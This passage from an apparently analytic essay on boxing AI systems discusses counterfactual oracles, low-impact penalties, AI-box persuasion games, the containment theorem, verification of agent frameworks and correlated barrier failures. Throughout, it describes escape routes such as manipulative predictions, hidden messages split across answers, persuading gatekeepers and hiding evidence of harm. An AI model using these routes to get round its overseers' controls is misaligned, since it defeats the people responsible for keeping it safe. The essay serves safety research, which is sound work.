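Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Once a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a published prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and after people read this the company earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. An oracle rewarded for being right *after* publication would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make it accurate by changing the company's earnings to $4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5$.

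The counterfactual oracle is therefore often wrong about the world its readers live in. For some questions, readers want this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers hope their own response will make the prediction false. The paper also proposes a variation in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the agent uses for planning.

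The method works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it whenever an erasure happens. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict this and account for the second one's influence. The scoring system must also resist manipulation.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But the combined message can be dangerous even if each half is harmless, and both oracles would gain if it freed them. The designers can avoid this by checking the first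 half and rewarding the first oracle before they run the second. If half an answer means nothing by itself, they can't check it and have to skip the question.

Both designs also need an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current answer. An oracle with longer-term aims could spread a plan over many safe-looking answers, or use one answer to continue its work after it had shut down, as the photographing craft might use its camera buoy. These designs therefore lack the fatal box's intended advantage, which was to work whatever the agent wanted.

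### Outputs that are useless alone

Instead of limiting what an AI says, designers could penalize it for changing the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the score

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at its task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts. To find $R$, the AI compares the future it expects with the future it would expect if nobody had managed to turn it on. The comparison might cover billions of unrelated facts, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that it would be very hard to take over the world without disturbing some of them.

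Turning $\mu$ down until the AI does something useful may not be safe. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | $u$ | $R$ | Score if $\mu = 0.06$ | Score if $\mu = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A modest, useful plan | 0.3 | 10 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| A drastic plan | 1 | 20 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

As the designers lower $\mu$ past 0.05, the AI goes straight from doing nothing to the drastic plan, because the modest plan isn't best at any setting. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of this kind of jump, and add that for some tasks every useful action has a large impact.

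They get around this by splitting the output. For example, people have a laser that could deflect an approaching asteroid but don't know where to aim it. They ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser has just one correct coordinate and misses, so supplying that coordinate changes almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. But if either AI slipped a harmful message into its answer, or escaped, it would have a large impact even with the other off, and the penalty would apply.

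The same test would count against a boxed craft's call for help, because a tug coming to the rescue would be a noticeable effect even if nobody else sent a message. The test would still let the craft supply half of something its owners wanted.

This depends on neither AI finding out that the other is running. Armstrong and Levinstein say that two robots able to meet would have to invent complicated reasons for what they saw, and might then do almost anything. Keeping the AIs apart and asking only for outputs that split this neatly could avoid this, but it rules out most of the work people would want from them. An AI might also alter the part of itself that estimates its impact. Armstrong and Levinstein don't claim to have closed every loophole, and they warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, even if it still isn't safe.

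*Reduced impact AI* is a post describing a similar design, which lets the AI affect the future through a single output channel and penalizes any other trace it leaves. In its version of the laser story, the AI supplies the coordinates and then turns itself off. A commenter objected that an AI judged on the state of the world in 50 years could do great damage for 49 and spend the last year hiding the evidence. The reply was that it would have to recreate all the art, engineering and people that would otherwise have existed, and replace the light that had already left the solar system. That is a good answer about hiding a catastrophe, but according to the post, the permitted message could still be very dangerous and needs its own precautions.

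### An agent that prefers to stay inside

Designers might also try to build an agent that has no wish to leave. Suppose they give it a medical problem, a week, plenty of energy and a sealed building of 10,000 cubic meters in which it may do whatever it likes. At the end of the week it must leave a printed book with the answer and shut down. Such an agent would have no reason to call a tug, even if it could.

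It is hard to define "inside". The building has to give off heat, and everything in it exerts a very slight gravitational pull on everything outside. If the rule allows "heat and radiation", a nuclear explosion arguably complies. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* raises a similar concern about a laser that an AI might build to blast the outside world. The designers also have to define the agent, which is as hard here as it is for an AI that is meant to shut itself off. If the rules mention electrons, the agent might adopt a new theory of physics in which electrons don't exist and conclude that the rules no longer mean anything.

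They could reply with a broader rule that the outside world should end up as it would have if the agent had spent the week in another universe. That is a version of reduced impact, and it needs the same kind of exception for the book. A wish to stay inside also helps least with the book. An agent that runs short of time or equipment doesn't want to leave, but it might want people to bring in more equipment or run it for another week. If it cares about nothing after the first week, an extension is worthless to it, and the book may contain only the best treatment it could find in seven days, which could be very poor.

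### How well AI already persuades

The harm an AI can do through a text channel depends partly on how well it can persuade its readers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

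The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the better performers. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
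|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3%.

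The result most relevant to boxing came when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The narrower channel made the AI less persuasive, but it was still as persuasive as world-class debaters. By the measure in the table of bits, a 50-word message still carries more than 1,000 bits, so this result provides little evidence about an AI that can answer only "yes" or "no".

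These figures come from paid volunteers who gave opinions or small donations, so they don't measure the chance that an AI could talk its way out. None of the volunteers was guarding anything, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI. Shifting their average agreement by 13 points is very different from getting a determined operator to break a rule when that operator knows the AI wants to get out and has orders to refuse.

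However, a warning might help less than hoped. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The AI's effect on attitudes did mostly wear off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months after the conversations. That decline matters in an election campaign, but a boxed AI has to persuade its operator only long enough to open the box.

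### The AI-box games

Long before these experiments, Yudkowsky had grown tired of hearing that an AI would be harmless if people kept it isolated in a computer. His usual answer, he recalls in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, was that "Humans are not secure systems". In 2002 he began testing this in typed conversations, playing a boxed AI while volunteers played the gatekeeper. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he persuaded three of five gatekeepers to let him out.

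The only rules the players agreed on for the first two games were to talk for at least two hours and keep the conversation secret. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in one game and $20 in the other. He wrote fuller rules afterwards. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into releasing the AI unknowingly doesn't count.

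The games made a lasting impression on people who study AI risk. They show that some sane people will open the box in a game, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone would open a real one. Three releases out of five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, and they weren't. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders can't tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds, or whether it would have worked on someone guarding a real machine. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $20. On the other hand, a real AI might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could also win by tricking people, which his rules exclude.

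### People with reasons of their own

Some people would loosen an agent's limits without any persuasion from it. The computer described earlier stops when its 500 watt-hour battery runs down after ten hours. Recharging it costs well under a dollar. If its answers earn the owner $1,000 an hour, each recharge is worth $10,000, and the owner can work that out unaided. The shadow price of fuel measured what the agent would gain from a looser limit, but the owner also has a shadow price, which rises as the agent's answers improve.

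Owners may loosen the limit on communication for the same reason. An oracle that writes pages is worth more than one that answers only "yes" or "no", and one that can hold a conversation or operate machinery may be worth more still. An owner who keeps to short answers may lose customers to a competitor who doesn't. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also mentions an AI so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off. An AI could become that important without planning to, if it were useful enough for long enough.

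A competitor might break in for another reason, to steal the software and run a copy with no limits. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the most persuasive systems to add to the power of whoever controls them, which gives campaigns, companies and governments a reason to want one. Outsiders can bring their own tools, money and staff, and may have years to prepare.

Cutting off the agent's communication stops it from asking for any of this, but people can still come on their own. They threaten premise 4 of the original argument because they can add to what the agent can do while it runs. They can also restart it after it has stopped. Designers could require two people with separate keys to recharge the machine, or arrange for the hardware to be destroyed as soon as it shuts down. These precautions may be sensible, but the keys restrict people, and work only as long as both keyholders still want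 the agent to stop.

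## What a proof of no escape would show

Keyholders and self-destructing hardware protect a box against people. Designers would also like a proof that the agent itself can't get out, but a well-known theorem seems to imply that no such proof is possible.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that takes in the state of the world, $D$, and acts on the world according to the result. The paper assumes that the program can carry out any computation a computer can. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise.

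Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes with a correct answer about whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, to prove that no such procedure exists.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

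The rest of the argument turns a harm checker into a halting checker:

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running $T$ in isolation hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when $T$ stops.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. Its answer also says whether $T$ stops.

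In symbols,

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

This would work for every $T$ and $I$, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem, and that in practice people will have to accept some rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws a stronger conclusion. It counts the theorem as one of five reasons to give up on complete containment and manage the risk instead.

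For Alfonseca and colleagues, containment means filtering out harmful programs while letting harmless ones through, which requires predicting what each program will do. A fatal box, however, is meant to make the agent destroy itself whichever plan it picks, so its designers don't need to know anything about the agent's program.

### One procedure and one proof

The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, points out that the theorem applies only to arbitrary programs.

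Alfonseca and colleagues expect formal verification, which means proving things about software, to be little help. They say it works only for highly restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would not be one of them. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about how hard such a proof would be, which the theorem doesn't settle.

Some programs are very short, yet nobody has been able to prove whether they are safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but proving that the safe will stay shut would mean proving the conjecture, which nobody has done yet.

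Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody sets out to write one. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions in a simple language and set aside the few whose behavior he couldn't determine. Among the rest, every program that ever performed a forbidden operation did so within 128 steps. He describes the obstacle as coming from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for an agent looking for a gap in its box, because such an agent is more like an adversary.

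A gatekeeper can also reject whatever it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle notes that the Linux operating system already does this with small programs submitted to run inside its core. It rejects some harmless ones, which the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't allow.

### Machines that run out of memory and time

The halting problem is about machines with unlimited memory and time. A machine with $m$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^m$ states. If it receives no outside input, after that many steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat, so a checker can always find out which by running it for long enough.

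"Long enough" may be impractically long. A system with 100 bits of memory, enough to store about 12 characters of text, has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible states. At a billion states per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years.

No checker can avoid this in general. Pérez-Acle proves that for any checker that is always right, some program takes roughly as long to check as to run. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's halting problem argument. The program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is never wrong must take so long that the program's time runs out before it gets an answer.

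Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make a similar point about neural networks. An ordinary network always finishes its calculation, so one could in principle test it on every input, but there are $2^L$ different inputs of $L$ bits. They would rather build systems out of parts already proved safe, and force each system to halt after a fixed number of steps.

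A fatal box forces the AI inside it to halt. The computer with the 500 watt-hour battery stops within ten hours whatever program it runs, and knowing this doesn't require reading the code. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the claim that the computer will stop.

No log, however long, can prove that the computer will *stay* stopped and that nobody will ever plug it in again. Pérez-Acle shows that a finite record of a program's behavior can establish that something has happened, such as a shutdown in the ninth hour, but not that something will never happen.

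### Proofs about the box

Some recent work on formal guarantees also treats the AI as a complete unknown. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the software that connects an AI to the outside world by receiving its requests and carrying them out. Moon and Varshney compare their approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when the active controls fail.

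Moon and Varshney first write a simplified model of the software and a policy on what the software may do to the outside world. They then prove that the model obeys the policy for every sequence of requests the AI could make, and that each step of the real software matches a step of the model. The AI appears in the proof only as a procedure with no code inside, which may return any request of the permitted type. A computer checks the proof in Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, and believe they are the first to verify such a framework this way.

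A proof that covers every possible choice is what the boxing argument requires, and it holds however clever the AI is. But it assumes what Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity", meaning that everything the AI does to the outside world passes through the verified software. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware, such as a Linux flaw they mention that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

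The proof also doesn't cover what a permitted message will do to its reader. Even if it shows that the craft's software never transmits to an unlisted address, people at the listed addresses could still respond by sending a tug.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification of this kind has a ceiling. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system, and any large enough $n$, the system can't prove of any particular $x$ that

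$$x \text{ complies with the policy, and the complexity of } x \text{ is more than } n$$

If it could, a short program could search through all the system's proofs, find the first such $x$ and print it, even though supposedly no short program can produce that $x$.

This doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that formal systems can't prove the second half of the statement, about complexity, so the failure may have nothing to do with the policy. If the policy is that no engine command may exceed 4 m/s², a checker can read a log of a million random commands and confirm that every one complies without proving that the log is complex.

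Hasan's practical advice is more useful than the theorem. Hasan recommends having each output carry its own proof instead of looking for one verifier that recognizes all good behavior. The designers of a fatal box are in a similar position because they want a proof about one box.

A proof that an AI cannot escape a physical box has to include a model of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programs that aim to guarantee safety, including work on verified models of how an AI affects its surroundings. It says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

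### What no intelligence can get around

Some physical limits don't depend on engineering. An agent can't create energy, change its momentum without pushing on something, or send a signal faster than light. It also can't know a fact if it has received no information that bears on that fact. The limits on energy and momentum can doom an agent directly, while the limits on signals and knowledge can only cut it off from something that would have saved it.

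Suppose a craft with a mass of 100 kg is drifting through empty space toward the familiar wall, 1,000 m away, at 100 m/s. To clear the edge it has to change its velocity by about 29 m/s, even if it does so immediately. Momentum is conserved, so it has to throw part of itself the other way. If it throws away a fraction $f$ of its mass $M$ and changes its velocity by $\Delta v$, then by conservation of energy it needs at least

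$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} M (\Delta v)^2 \, \frac{1-f}{f}$$

whether it uses a rocket, a spring or something nobody has invented.

| Distance from the wall | Velocity change needed | Energy needed if it can shed half its mass | Energy needed if it can shed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 29 m/s | 41 kJ | 4.6 kJ |
| 200 m | 83 m/s | 346 kJ | 38 kJ |

Suppose the designers know that the craft can't draw on more than 4 kJ or shed more than half its mass. It then needs roughly 10 times the energy it has at 1,000 m, and roughly 90 times at 200 m. Greater intelligence can't reduce these safety margins. But if the craft can shed 90% of its mass and still count as surviving, the margin at 1,000 m is barely more than 1.

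The limits have to be severe for this to work, since 41 kJ is roughly the energy in four AA batteries. The doomed craft from earlier carries far more than that in its tank. It is doomed by its weak engine rather than by the conservation laws alone, and an agent can get around that sort of limit by throwing out its cargo.

Energy is also hard to count. The 500 watt-hour battery holds 1.8 million joules, but burning one kilogram of ordinary plastic in air releases more than 20 times as much. The designers would have to count the computer's own casing as fuel unless they kept the computer in a vacuum, where the plastic couldn't burn.

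The speed of light limits how soon help can arrive. The doomed craft can last at most 13.8 seconds, and its call for help has to reach somebody before the help can set out. Even if the help traveled at the speed of light, it could come from no more than about 2 million km away, or five times the distance to the Moon. If the nearest tug is twice that far away, the designers have a margin of 2. But this limit rules out only help that the craft asks for, because a tug might already be on its way. The limit is also useless for a box that takes ten hours to kill its agent, since a signal could go to Neptune and back in that time.

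Missing information is a different kind of limit. Suppose someone holds up between one and five fingers behind their back. If each number is equally likely and nothing gives the answer away, no guesser has a better than 20% chance of being right, however intelligent they are or however long they think.

Those conditions matter, though. If people choose three fingers 40% of the time, a guesser who knows this will be right 40% of the time. The guesser might learn more from a mirror or a twitch in the person's forearm, so designers shouldn't assume that an agent lacks a fact just because nobody told it.

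They can be much more confident about a number that a machine has just generated at random. If the craft's reserve fuel is behind a valve that opens only with a random 40-bit code, one guess has about a 1 in a trillion chance of opening it, and a thousand guesses have about a 1 in a billion chance. Each extra bit halves the chance. Locking the valve doesn't by itself ensure that the craft will be destroyed, and the code protects the fuel only if there is no other way to open the valve.

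### From the model to the world

Designers could calculate from all this that the agent has a one in a billion chance of escaping. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is the chance of escape only if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may not be.

Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is wrong, $a$ the agent's chance of escaping if the argument is sound, and $b$ its chance of escaping if the argument is wrong. Its overall chance of escaping is then

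$$a(1-q) + bq$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the designers' model is wrong, and that if it is, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-4}$$

or about 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 times higher than the proof suggests, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference.

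A 1 in 1,000 chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody fixed until the collider had been running for five years.

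They separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had an error in its model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric.

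For the doomed craft, the theory is Newton's laws, which are accurate enough at 100 m/s, and the arithmetic is easy to check. The model is by far the weakest part because it assumes that the craft's mass stays the same. Omitting a possible action from the designers' list is also an error in the model.

The 1 in 10 is harder to defend than the 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea what that figure should be. Many errors would be harmless, such as a wall that is slightly wider than the designers thought. But if an error leaves a way out, a cleverer agent is more likely to find it, so intelligence matters here even though it made no difference inside the proof. At worst, the agent always escapes when the model is wrong, which makes the total chance of escape 1 in 1,000.

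### Margins, short runs and independent barriers

Designers can bring these numbers down. With a wide safety margin, most errors no longer matter. If the craft has a tenth of the energy it needs, the designers can be wrong by a factor of five about its batteries and it will still crash. Suppose the margin cuts the chance of escape, given an error, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The total falls to about 1 in a million. (Ord and colleagues use these numbers in their own example.)

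Short runs leave less time for anything to interfere. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour that a stranger refuels the machine, the chance is about 58% over a year, 0.1% over ten hours, and 1 in 2.6 million over the doomed craft's 14 seconds. But a short run doesn't help with an error present from the start, because the craft needs only a few seconds to throw out its cargo.

Barriers that fail independently help most. If the agent has to get past two of them and each fails 1 time in 10,000, both fail only 1 time in 100 million. Arguments can back each other up in the same way. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, in which each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. The study argued that any such black hole would quickly decay, that one that didn't decay could not lose its electric charge, and that even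 a stable, neutral one would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet.

But independence is a strong assumption. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail 1 time in 10, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai also examined seven real safety techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many of their weaknesses.

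Even a small chance of a shared failure can greatly increase the total risk. If the two barriers above also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing together for some shared reason, the total chance that both fail is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than if they were independent.

It is easy to find reasons why a box's barriers might fail together. Moon and Varshney recommend running their verified software inside an ordinary sandbox, so that each can make up for the other's failures. That is sensible, but both run on the same hardware, and a fault there could defeat both. Similarly, two keyholders may have the same boss. Shared faults are more dangerous with an agent trying to get out than with accidents alone, because the agent will look for the one fault that disables every barrier at once.

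The designers' own understanding is the hardest thing to make independent. If one team calculates that the craft can't stop in time and another that it can't steer around the wall, they have checked each other's arithmetic, but if both took the craft's mass from the same data sheet, neither has checked whether the cargo can come loose and change that mass.
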